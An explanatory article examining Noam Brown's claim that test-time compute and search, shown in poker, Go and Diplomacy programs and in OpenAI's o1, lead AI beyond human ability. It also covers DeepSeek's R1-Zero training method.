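# Noam Brown and OpenAI on test-time search as the route to superhuman reasoning

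## What does Noam Brown claim about giving AI time to think?

Noam Brown is a research scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He co-created the first programs to defeat top players at no-limit poker and led the research on Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy at human level, according to the biography accompanying his University of Washington lecture, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI* (Brown, 2024). He joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped create o1, a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers.

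Brown argues that the field spent heavily on training AI systems and neglected another way to improve them, which is to let the trained system compute for longer on each question. He holds that a little extra computation at the moment of answering can help as much as a vast increase in training, and that a general form of this approach will take AI past human ability.

### The basic concepts

Pretraining means training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. It is a form of imitation, because the model learns to produce what people produced in the same situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries things instead of copying examples, and an algorithm adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher reward, much as a child learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error.

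When Brown talks about a model "thinking", he means test-time compute, also called inference compute, which is the computation a system uses on a question after its training is over. For a student, years of study correspond to training, and the twenty minutes spent on an exam question correspond to test-time compute. One way to use test-time compute is search, which means considering several possible moves or lines of reasoning before choosing one.

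A model trained only by imitation can be expected to stop near human level, because its training rewards it for matching what people wrote, including the mistakes they usually make. On the podcast No Priors in early 2023, while he still worked at Meta, Brown described a version of this problem in board games. Models trained only on huge collections of human chess and Go games fell short of expert play, even when instructed to play like a grandmaster, and he blamed the lack of planning. In June 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that training on internet text, like training on human Go games, gives a strong model but not a superhuman one.

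The parallel is suggestive but not conclusive. A language model takes in far more text than anyone could read, so it may exceed every individual in breadth of knowledge while still imitating people. Brown also doesn't treat imitation as a hard limit. He allows that pretraining might reach superintelligence with a large enough budget, but he objects to the cost.

### How the argument developed

He made that objection over a meal in late 2021 with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Brown later told Latent Space that when Sutskever asked when he expected artificial general intelligence, he said it was quite far away. He argued that language models were general but had no general way of reasoning. Scaling them up by a few more orders of magnitude would make them more capable, and a quadrillion dollars might even buy superintelligence, but developers would "hit the limits of what's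 economically feasible" well before that. The field therefore needed something besides pretraining, and Brown expected that finding it would take a long time.

Sutskever agreed about the need and thought the problem might not be so hard. Sutskever was right, and Brown says his own expectation was wrong. Brown did not know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it. He says OpenAI saw conclusive signs of success in October or November 2023, about two years after the meal.

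The story is a recollection from 2025, but Brown was making the same economic case in public well before o1 appeared. On No Priors he put the cost of training a leading model at about $50 million. He could imagine $500 million within a year or two, and $5 billion for a government or a very large company, but he doubted that anyone would spend $100 billion. That left room for training spending to grow roughly 100-fold. He estimated that matching the effect of search in Go through training alone would take 100,000 times as much training, and 100,000 times $50 million is $5 trillion. An answer from a language model cost about a penny, and nobody was trying to find out what an hour of computation would produce.

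In *Noam Brown, FAIR*, a February 2023 interview with Imbue, Brown said researchers were scaling up training "but the inference cost is still fixed". (FAIR is Meta's research laboratory.) Poker and Go programs did use extra computation while playing, but their methods were specific to each game. He said a truly general method would bring "huge, huge gains".

When Brown announced in July 2023 that he was joining OpenAI, he wrote that he would try to make the methods from games general. If he succeeded, the result might one day be language models "1,000x better than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. One can measure a thousandfold saving in training compute, but there is no scale on which a model is a thousand times better, so the number is best read as a statement of ambition.

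The University of Washington lecture followed on 23 May 2024. Its abstract runs from the chess computer Deep Blue through AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, to Cicero, and stresses the role of search and planning in all of them. It mentions only "potential future applications" in machine learning more broadly. Brown was probably being cautious because of company secrecy, since he later said he had been convinced for half a year by then.

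Five months later, Brown could speak freely in *AI Won't Plateau*, a talk at TEDAI in San Francisco on 22 October 2024. He began with cost. According to VoiceTube's transcript, he said GPT-2 cost about $5,000 to train in 2019, while the leading models of 2024 cost hundreds of millions. He called the fear that this must end in a plateau "a reasonable concern", and one he used to share. He was now confident that it would not, and said "want to bet?" to people who still expected AI to hit a wall. He explained his confidence with the story of his poker program, for which twenty seconds of thought had the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in model size and training. By that logic, a developer who wants a better model can either raise spending on training from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, or raise spending per question from a penny to ten cents. He granted that these results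 all came from games, and presented the newly released o1 as the sign that they carry over to language.

The choice is closer than it sounds, because a developer pays for training once but pays for thinking time on every question. An extra nine cents per question adds up to a billion dollars after about eleven billion questions, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will reach fairly soon. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) makes the general point that developers can spread the cost of training over all later use, but can increase inference only until the answers cost too much to be useful.

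Brown's own examples avoid this problem because each question has to be answered only once. He asked the TED audience who would pay more than a dollar for a new cancer treatment, then a thousand dollars, then a million, and he went on to better solar panels and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* is also fairly favorable to his position. When a model can solve a task by computing for longer, doing so often seems more efficient than further RL, and the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. But more RL also lets models solve some tasks that they could not have solved with any amount of test-time compute.

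Brown has not softened his position since. In a spring 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*), he said that the field still underestimates inference compute. In the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he asks developers to plot performance against computation instead of reporting one score per model.

### Three claims that need different evidence

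Brown tends to present these claims together, but some could be true without the others. One is that thinking time substitutes for a great deal of training. Researchers can test how much training it replaces in each domain by measuring how much performance improves with more thinking time and with more training.

A method that works in games may not be general enough for language. AlphaGo explored moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which works in chess and Go but fails in poker, as Brown knows from his own work on poker. However much extra thinking time helps in Go, that isn't evidence that it would help with essays or proofs. Better evidence would be the same method improving results on many different kinds of tasks.

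Another claim is that such a method leads past human ability. A general method that gains a lot from extra thinking time might still only bring weak models up to ordinary competence at a lower price, so testing the claim requires a comparison with the best people at a stated task. Brown's account of Go makes games weaker evidence for this claim. He told Latent Space that Go programs advanced through human data, then test-time compute, then self-play, in which a program trains on games against copies of itself. He credited self-play with taking them from around human level to far beyond it, and said in June 2025 that language models did not have that yet.

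### Which problems reward longer thinking

Brown explains the idea to general audiences using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is the fast, intuitive thinking people use to recognise a friendly face, and System 2 is the slow, methodical thinking they use to plan a holiday or work through a hard mathematics problem. In Brown's usage, training builds System 1 and test-time compute supplies System 2.

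The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show which problems benefit from slow thinking. Brown offers a more useful idea in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after o1's release. He calls it the generator-verifier gap, meaning the difference in difficulty between finding a correct solution and recognising one. Sudoku has a large gap. A puzzle with fifty empty squares can be filled in 9^50 ways, a 48-digit number, yet anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by confirming that each row, column and box holds the digits one to nine. Given unlimited time, a person could solve it just by trying grids and checking them. Recalling the capital of Bhutan, an example Brown discusses, has no such gap. More thinking won't help a person who doesn't know the answer, because even with a list of plausible cities they couldn't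 tell which was right. Most problems lie somewhere between the two.

Being able to recognise a right answer only helps if the system sometimes produces one. Francois Chaubard, the interviewer in The Transcript Desk's transcript, pressed Brown on this using two sorting methods. Bubble sort puts a list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. For a million items, merge sort needs roughly 20 million comparisons, whereas bubble sort can need 500 billion. Chaubard argued that a model trained only on examples of bubble sort would never discover merge sort by thinking. Brown conceded that case, but replied that developers pretrain on diverse data precisely so that the chance of finding something new is above zero. Once a model does find merge sort, he said, its speed shows that it is better. He compared this with people banging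 rocks together until somebody noticed a fire. He agreed that chance alone would take far too long, and said that human data points the search in promising directions.

The gap also suggests that reasoning models would be weak at tasks where it is hard to judge whether an answer is good. Brown told Latent Space that he was surprised how many established researchers expected the models to fail at such tasks. He pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that browses the web and writes reports. No simple test can mark such a report as correct, yet the product was popular and did well. This is decent evidence that longer thinking helps outside mathematics and code, but much weaker evidence of superhuman ability, because readers can tell a good report from a mediocre one without comparing it with the best a human expert could write.

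Brown also says that the underlying model must already be capable before extra thinking helps much. He called this point underappreciated when a host on Latent Space asked him where the System 1 and System 2 analogy fails, and said the same approach would have gained almost nothing on top of GPT-2. He then conceded that the analogy may still hold, because animals have much the same limit, and a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better. Which tasks need extra thinking also depends on the model. GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that answers without extended reasoning, could play legal and mostly sensible tic-tac-toe but made mistakes, and Brown thought it possible that a much larger model would play perfectly on intuition alone. He was still emphasizing the underlying model in September 2026, when he attributed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in mathematics mainly to a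 general and very strong model, and at most a tenth of it to running many copies together, as 许 reported in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese account of Brown's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

This condition is hard to reconcile with Brown's remark, reported by TechCrunch in March 2025, that reasoning models could have come decades earlier if researchers had known the right approach. Two years before, he had made a narrower claim on No Priors, that a result like his six-player poker program, which cost under $150 to train, was within reach twenty years earlier. That is believable for poker, but twenty years before o1 no language model was capable enough to benefit from time to think.

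### The "Bitter Lesson"

Brown likes to place his argument in the longer history described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily. In chess, researchers who had tried to encode human understanding lost out to massive search. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later, when search was combined with learning from self-play.

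Before o1, language models learned on an enormous scale through pretraining but did very little that resembled search. In the slides for his Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs* (2026), Brown asks whether there is a general way to scale inference compute in language models, and he ends with Sutton's sentence about search and learning. The slides also include a general technique that is not good enough, in which a model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. This raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the gains ran out before 100 attempts. Brown wants a method that works on many kinds of problem and keeps improving results as the computation grows.

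Sutton's essay supports Brown less than the closing quotation implies. Its examples of search winning are chess and Go. In its other main examples, speech recognition and computer vision, statistical and learning methods that used more computation won. Its evidence for search therefore comes from much the same games as Brown's own experience, and the essay gives no particular reason why search should carry over to language.

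Brown also disagrees with the stricter reading of the lesson, which holds that AI systems should start with no human knowledge. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, trained without human games and played better as a result, and he says learning from scratch then dominated RL research from 2017 to 2021. Attempts to do the same in the video game StarCraft went poorly, while pretraining on internet text proved extremely effective. He told The Transcript Desk's interviewer that learning everything through RL alone remains plausible in theory, but that he doesn't consider it the right path for the foreseeable future.

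## What did search add in poker, Go and Diplomacy?

Brown's first evidence came from heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. In spring 2015 Claudico, a program he built at Carnegie Mellon University with Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, lost to four leading specialists over 80,000 hands. In January 2017 Libratus, which he built with Sandholm, easily beat four specialists over 120,000 hands. Two of them had also played Claudico.

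### The two poker matches

Poker researchers measure results in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes at the start of each hand, so the unit works at any stakes. Claudico lost 732,713 chips with a big blind of 100 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Ganzfried (2015) in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Both margins are large. For comparison, Dong Kim, who played against both programs, beat another professional by 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands in a challenge match early in 2015.

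The 2017 result is also much more certain than Claudico's. Poker involves so much luck that even after 80,000 hands, Claudico's loss was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Libratus's win had a p-value of 0.0002, and it beat each of the four players individually.

Brown says Claudico lost in 2015 because it didn't think. In his TED talk, he said the program took about ten milliseconds over every decision, while the professionals sometimes took minutes. That is a simplification, because Ganzfried reports that Claudico computed its strategy for the final betting round in real time, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also describes it as combining a precomputed strategy with solving during play. This exception helps Brown's case, since Doug Polk, one of the professionals, told Ganzfried that he considered the final round the strongest part of Claudico's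 game.

Claudico also misjudged bets because it had prepared for only a few sizes and rounded every other bet to one of them. In one hand it rounded a raise down, so it calculated that it had about 7,000 chips at stake when it had close to 10,000, and it folded when it should have kept playing.

### How Libratus worked

Before the match, Libratus computed what Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, a strategy for a simplified version of the game. The full game has about 10^161 decision points, which the program reduced to about 10^12 by treating similar bets and similar hands as identical. It then played against itself. For each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and it shifted its play towards the alternatives with the highest totals. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy from this process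 approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run. Libratus used no records of human play.

Libratus used search during the match. When a hand reached the third of its four betting rounds, Libratus built a much more detailed model of the rest of that hand, without grouping cards, and solved it in real time. It built and solved a new model each time the opponent bet, so it could respond to the exact amount instead of rounding it.

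This is harder in poker than in chess, because the best play in one situation depends on what the players would do in others. Ganzfried gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. If a program assumes that its opponent picks each option a third of the time, every reply does equally well. The program might then always play rock, and a real opponent would soon switch to paper. Earlier poker programs took this risk by assuming that the opponent had been following the blueprint. Libratus instead let its imagined opponent choose, for each hand she might hold, between playing on in the newly solved situation and taking the payoff that the blueprint predicted for that hand. The new strategy therefore had to leave her about as badly off as before, whatever cards she held.

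Overnight, Libratus selected bet sizes that the professionals often used in the first betting round and that were far from any in the blueprint. It computed responses to them and added these to the blueprint for the next day.

Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the system used about 6 million core-hours for the blueprint (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), 3 million for solving during play and another 3 million for the repairs. If all of the solving time went on the match, Libratus used about 25 core-hours per hand. The solving ran on 50 supercomputer nodes for each game.

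Better algorithms soon reduced the computing power that search needed. In 2019 Brown's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker while running on 28 processor cores. Pluribus searched only a few moves ahead, whereas Libratus had always searched to the end of the hand.

### How much of the win came from search?

The two matches don't isolate the effect of search, because Libratus also had a better training algorithm, exact responses to unusual bets and the overnight repairs. Brown and Sandholm ran a cleaner test by playing versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 15. The same blueprint with search won by 63, give or take 28. This comparison still somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because the designers had left the blueprint coarse in the last two rounds,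 where Libratus would never play from it. They would have made those rounds more detailed in a program meant to play without search.

The most informative experiments are in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). They used simplified versions of poker, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect counter-strategy than an ideal strategy would. The program sorts hands into "buckets", and more buckets give a larger, more precise strategy. Brown and Sandholm varied the number of buckets and measured each strategy's exploitability with and without search. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the results with search use the paper's most refined search method.

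| Game | Buckets | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em (two betting rounds) | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em (more bet sizes) | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em (three betting rounds) | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

Search cut exploitability by a factor of about five to nine in every row, which is strong evidence that it helps even when the underlying strategy is already good. But the form of search mattered. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, the older method, which assumes the opponent follows the blueprint, raised exploitability from 41 to 397. A separate experiment tested a bet size that the program had not prepared for. Rounding the bet to a prepared size, the weakness that had hurt Claudico, gave an exploitability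 of 1,465, while solving a fresh response reduced it to 119.

### The 100,000-fold figure in poker

The 100,000-fold figure in Brown's TED talk comes from a calculation he explained in his Stanford CS25 lecture, *Strategic Games*. In a chart of exploitability against the number of buckets, a hundredfold increase in buckets cut exploitability by about half, while search cut it about sevenfold. He extended the line for programs without search and found that they would need about 100,000 times as many buckets to match the programs with search. In the first three or four years of his doctorate, he had scaled his poker models up by about 100 times.

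Brown's 2026 slides credit the chart to the 2017 paper, where only the turn hold'em results fit his description, and they closely reproduce his figure. With 2,000 buckets, search cut exploitability from 465 to 83, a factor of 5.6. Each hundredfold increase in buckets divides exploitability by 1.98, so matching that reduction with more buckets alone would take about two and a half such increases, or roughly 108,000 times as many buckets.

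But the line can't be extended that far. Turn hold'em has about 55 million distinct card situations for each sequence of bets. Multiplying 2,000 buckets by about 28,000 would give each situation its own bucket, and grouping cards would no longer cause any error. In the two flop games, 200 buckets with search did almost as well as 30,000 without it, so search was worth a little less than a 150-fold increase, which is far smaller. The figure for turn hold'em is so large partly because adding buckets helped so little in that game.

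The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one in the talk. Search made a large difference in all three games, but the amount of scaling it replaced ranged from about a hundredfold to many thousandfold. The chart also measures only the size of the strategy. A bigger strategy would normally need more training, but the experiment did not measure how much.

### Go, with and without search

Brown's estimate for Go is based on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play. Its neural network suggests promising moves for a given position and estimates who is winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses those suggestions to explore possible continuations, spends more effort on the ones that look good, and picks a move based on the results.

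Go researchers compare players by Elo rating, in which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. *truth from zero* (2017) rates AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Without search during play, the network alone was rated about 3,000. Brown puts the superhuman threshold at around 3,600, so removing search took the program from far above the best humans to well below them. He used these ratings again in July 2023 when he announced his move to OpenAI.

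Brown converted the gap into an amount of training using a rule of thumb that gaining 120 Elo points requires doubling either model size and training or search. He rounded the gap to 2,000 points, which is about 16.7 doublings, or a factor of a little over 100,000. The full gap of 2,200 points would give a factor of about 330,000.

The rule agrees with measurements in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied Hex, a board game where two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using the same self-play method as AlphaZero. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time, an advantage of 120 Elo points. Jones's fitted line is slightly steeper, at 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, so a gap of 2,200 points would take only a 25,000-fold increase.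 The estimate for Go is therefore accurate to within perhaps a factor of ten, assuming Go behaves like Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) gives some support for a common pattern, reporting that other researchers found similar scaling with training in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones also measured the trade-off by testing trained players with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. Ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search. Brown told his TED audience that the exchange was roughly ten for ten, according to VoiceTube's transcript. The difference compounds, so at Jones's rate, replacing 100,000 times as much training would take about 760,000 times as much search. The experiment covered a much smaller range, since going from 1 position to 512 is worth about 200 times as much training at that rate. For each trained network, the gains from further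 search also eventually levelled off.

AlphaGo Zero's 3,000-point network learned most of its play from searches run during training. In self-play, search turned the network's suggestions into stronger moves, and the training algorithm then adjusted the network towards those moves. Jones describes this as an amplification process that takes the network from random to superhuman play with no human input. Brown said in the Stanford CS25 lecture that without search in training AlphaGo Zero "wouldn't even get off the ground". The Go result is therefore stronger evidence that search and learning work together than that one can replace the other.

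### Diplomacy, where other players must cooperate

Self-play doesn't need to account for human habits in Go and two-player poker because an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose to anyone in the long run. Brown points out that this guarantee holds only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Pluribus still won at six-player poker, which the guarantee doesn't cover, but poker gives players little reason to cooperate.

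Diplomacy depends on cooperation among its seven players, who control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. An army usually needs support from another unit to take a defended territory, and that unit may belong to another player, who may have lied about helping. A program trained only with copies of itself could develop conventions that work among the copies but that people wouldn't understand. Brown gives the example of language, since nothing in self-play would lead a program to negotiate in English.

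Brown's team at Meta found that a Diplomacy program trained only to imitate human players was just as strong as the games it learned from, and was easy to manipulate. If a player thanked it for agreeing to support an attack on Paris, it tended to give that support even if it had not agreed, because in its training data such messages appeared only after a real agreement.

The team's solution was to search for good moves while penalising departures from human play. Jacob and colleagues introduced the method, called piKL, in 2022, and Bakhtin and colleagues developed it further the same year. In its simplest form, the program chooses a move a with probability proportional to

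τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose the move, Q(a) is the move's expected value, and λ sets how closely the program keeps to human play. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth one point more. With λ at 5, the program chooses B about 12% of the time. With λ at 0.5 the figure is 45%, and with λ at 0.25 it is 86%. As λ approaches zero, human play stops mattering.

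The method also predicted human moves better than imitation alone did. Human players look ahead, so a network that copies their moves without looking ahead makes blunders they would avoid.

Cicero combined this kind of planning with a language model trained on about 50,000 human games of Diplomacy. For each message, it went through the following steps:

1. A model predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
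2. piKL improved those predictions and chose Cicero's own move.
3. The program gave the language model the planned moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to, and the language model wrote several candidate messages that fitted them.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsense or likely to damage the plan.

The last step was necessary because the language model had little strategic sense. In preliminary testing it produced this message for a country Cicero was about to attack: "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant." The filter estimated how the other player would respond to each message and rejected those that made Cicero's planned move worse.

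Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people and scored more than twice the human average. Brown (2023) places it in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and it came second among the 19 who played at least five. He called this a strong human level and did not claim it was superhuman. The league tested only the complete system, so the result does not measure how much the planning added.

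### What carries over to language

The best reason to expect similar gains in language comes from Jones, who was at first surprised that search could replace so much training. Jones argues that training has to improve a system's answers to every question it might face, while computation during answering has to improve only one answer. This argument isn't specific to games, but it doesn't predict how large the gain will be. The gain differed among three versions of poker, which is a good reason not to expect the figure of 100,000 to hold for essays or proofs.

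The search methods themselves don't carry over to language. Monte Carlo tree search relies on rules that determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. Libratus needed a chip value for every possible ending. Cicero came closest to language, but it planned only moves on the board, where the rules are exact. Its estimates of how well a position would turn out didn't depend on what the players had said, so it couldn't plan a conversation several messages ahead or weigh how a lie would hurt it later.

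In the Stanford lecture, Brown defined search broadly as any way of using more computation to get better results. He said that a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering, already did something similar. The general method he hoped for would have to work without exact rules or a final score, because most questions people ask a language model have neither.

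## How does o1 think for longer, and does that take it beyond imitation?

Even before o1, a language model could do better by writing out its working. Giambattista Parascandolo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 to study reasoning, showed some of his early experiments at OpenAI's online event *Learning to Reason with LLMs* in October 2024. He had given GPT-3 a problem about a shop that sold 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. The model gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, but 46 is the number of bags. When he told it to think first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and reached the correct total of 322.

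The chains of thought that GPT-3 wrote in response to such prompts were short and unreliable. Models couldn't easily learn better ones from pretraining because, as Parascandolo put it, "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". A published proof, for example, leaves out the failed attempts. OpenAI instead used RL to have the model develop its own way of reasoning.

### How OpenAI trained o1

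OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes a large-scale RL algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. During training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. OpenAI has not published the algorithm.

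Hunter Lightman, another of the researchers, told Sequoia Capital that he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, partly by building special-purpose systems. An early o1 model scored higher than all of them. When he read its chains of thought, he saw that it would write that something was wrong and look for another approach. He had doubted that a model that only predicts the next piece of text would ever do this. Brown said the team had discussed at length how to build in such backtracking, but when they let the model think for longer as a baseline, it began doing so on its own.

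Nobody designed the backtracking, but the model may have first learned it from human writing. People sometimes write "wait, that's wrong" in forum posts and worked solutions, and the pretraining data probably includes examples. RL could then have made backtracking common because it led to more right answers.

Brown was one of many people behind this work. OpenAI credits 21 foundational contributors, including Brown, Lightman, Parascandolo and Sutskever, and lists Jerry Tworek as the overall lead. Lightman remembered Brown mainly for persistently advocating that the model be given longer to think. Brown asked at several points in the project why the team didn't do this, and each time they did, the model improved.

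### What o1 gained on a mathematics exam

OpenAI's best-known results come from the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States.

| Model | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One answer | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | Most common of 64 answers | 13.4% |
| o1 | One answer | 74.4% |
| o1 | Most common of 64 answers | 83.3% |
| o1 | Best of 1,000 answers, as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

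(The main text of the announcement reports 12% for GPT-4o, between the two figures in the appendix.) The last score would have placed o1 among the top 500 students in the country, which is excellent but not superhuman.

Giving GPT-4o 64 attempts and taking the most common answer added only four points, so o1's lead can't come only from spending more computation on each question. OpenAI had also trained o1 to use that computation. The jump from GPT-4o's 9.3% to o1's 74.4% reflects both extra training and extra thinking, so it doesn't show how much of one can replace the other.

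OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on the exam, one against the compute used for RL and one against test-time compute. Accuracy rises smoothly on both, but the compute axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points, so each gain takes about twice as much compute as the one before. Brown granted on the Sequoia podcast that returns diminish as a model thinks for longer. Jones calculated the rate at which test-time compute can replace training compute in Hex, but outsiders can't do the same for o1 because the charts don't give the actual amounts of compute.

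The gains were also uneven across subjects. When human trainers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis. They did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks.

### One step of training, in a published method

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method in January 2025 that shows how such training can work, though o1's may differ. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers describe a model called R1-Zero, which they trained by RL straight after pretraining, without showing it any human-written solutions in between. The algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. A single step goes like this:

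1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with a chain of thought before every answer.
2. A simple program scores the answers. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in coding it runs the submitted program on test cases. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format.
3. For each question, the algorithm compares every answer with the other 15. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
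4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer earns 1 point, and all 16 follow the format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, it gets about +3.9, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

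The algorithm applies the same adjustment to the whole text of an answer, without identifying which line of reasoning was good, so training has to separate useful habits from accidental ones over millions of answers. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score with one answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. It also began to use the word "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both length and accuracy jumped. These results are good independent support for what Lightman and Brown described at OpenAI.

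### In what sense does o1 search?

Before joining OpenAI, Brown worked on games in which a separate program did the searching. Doing the same kind of explicit tree search with a language model would mean treating a partial solution as the position and possible next steps as the moves.

A simpler option is parallel sampling, in which the model writes many independent answers and some rule picks one. The two best scores in the AIME table used it. OpenAI also used it at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with a version of o1 trained further on programming. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. Random picks would have averaged 156 points, and a selection strategy raised this to 213, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, so the sampling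 had found many solutions that the strategy couldn't pick out.

At Stanford, Brown illustrated the limit of parallel sampling with majority-vote scores that flatten as more samples are added. In notes on the lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu explains that the samples tend to repeat the same mistakes and that the right answer may not be the most common one. Brown's slides describe parallel methods as faster but less compute-efficient than a single chain of thought, where each step can build on earlier ones.

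o1 mostly explores inside that single chain. At the forum event, Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI walked through an example in which o1 had to crack a cipher. It counted letters, considered anagrams, tried simple substitutions and rejected them. Eventually it noticed that each pair of letters stood for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so that O and Y, the 15th and 25th letters, give T, the 20th. It tested the rule on the rest of the example and then decoded the message. El-Kishky described this as "exploring within the context itself". All the failed attempts stay in the text, so the model can take them into account when choosing what to try next.

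OpenAI has said little about whether o1 also uses a tree search. One of its researchers said in a Twitter Q&A that o1 was a single model and not a system, which suggests that no separate search program is involved. Brown told Sequoia Capital that how o1 thinks, unlike Monte Carlo tree search, works across many domains. *o1 a technical primer* quotes him as saying that the team had been strategizing about how to enable such behaviour and the model was "just figuring [it] out on its own".

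The fullest argument against a hidden tree search is Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, from late 2024. Its author had first guessed that o1 searched over reasoning steps with a separate checker, but came to think that RL on checkable answers could explain everything. Even OpenAI's chart of accuracy against thinking time could be produced without a search program, by sampling many ordinary answers and grouping them by length. He was inferring this from outside OpenAI, but DeepSeek's results about a month later made it much more plausible.

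DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search and given it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons given in DeepSeek's report. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments at every step, so the search tree grows far too quickly. DeepSeek limited the number of branches, but then the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to judge unfinished reasoning, and that model was hard to train.

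That failure doesn't rule out tree search for language. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses it in RL training and branches only once every 256 word fragments, which keeps the tree to about 64 levels. But R1-Zero reached its results without tree search. The value of computing for longer carried over from Brown's game research, but RL replaced the hand-built search algorithm.

### The case that RL goes beyond imitation

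Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, but the reward in R1-Zero's training depends on whether the answer is correct, so a strange method that works gets the same reward as a textbook one. DeepSeek's researchers skipped human demonstrations, arguing that a model trained to copy human reasoning can do no better than its examples and may never explore better approaches that people don't use.

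A researcher in OpenAI's launch video made a similar point from experience. According to VoiceTube's captions, the researcher had an "aha moment" on seeing that a model trained by RL on its own chains of thought "can do even better" than one trained on chains written by people. OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the advantage was or how good the human examples were.

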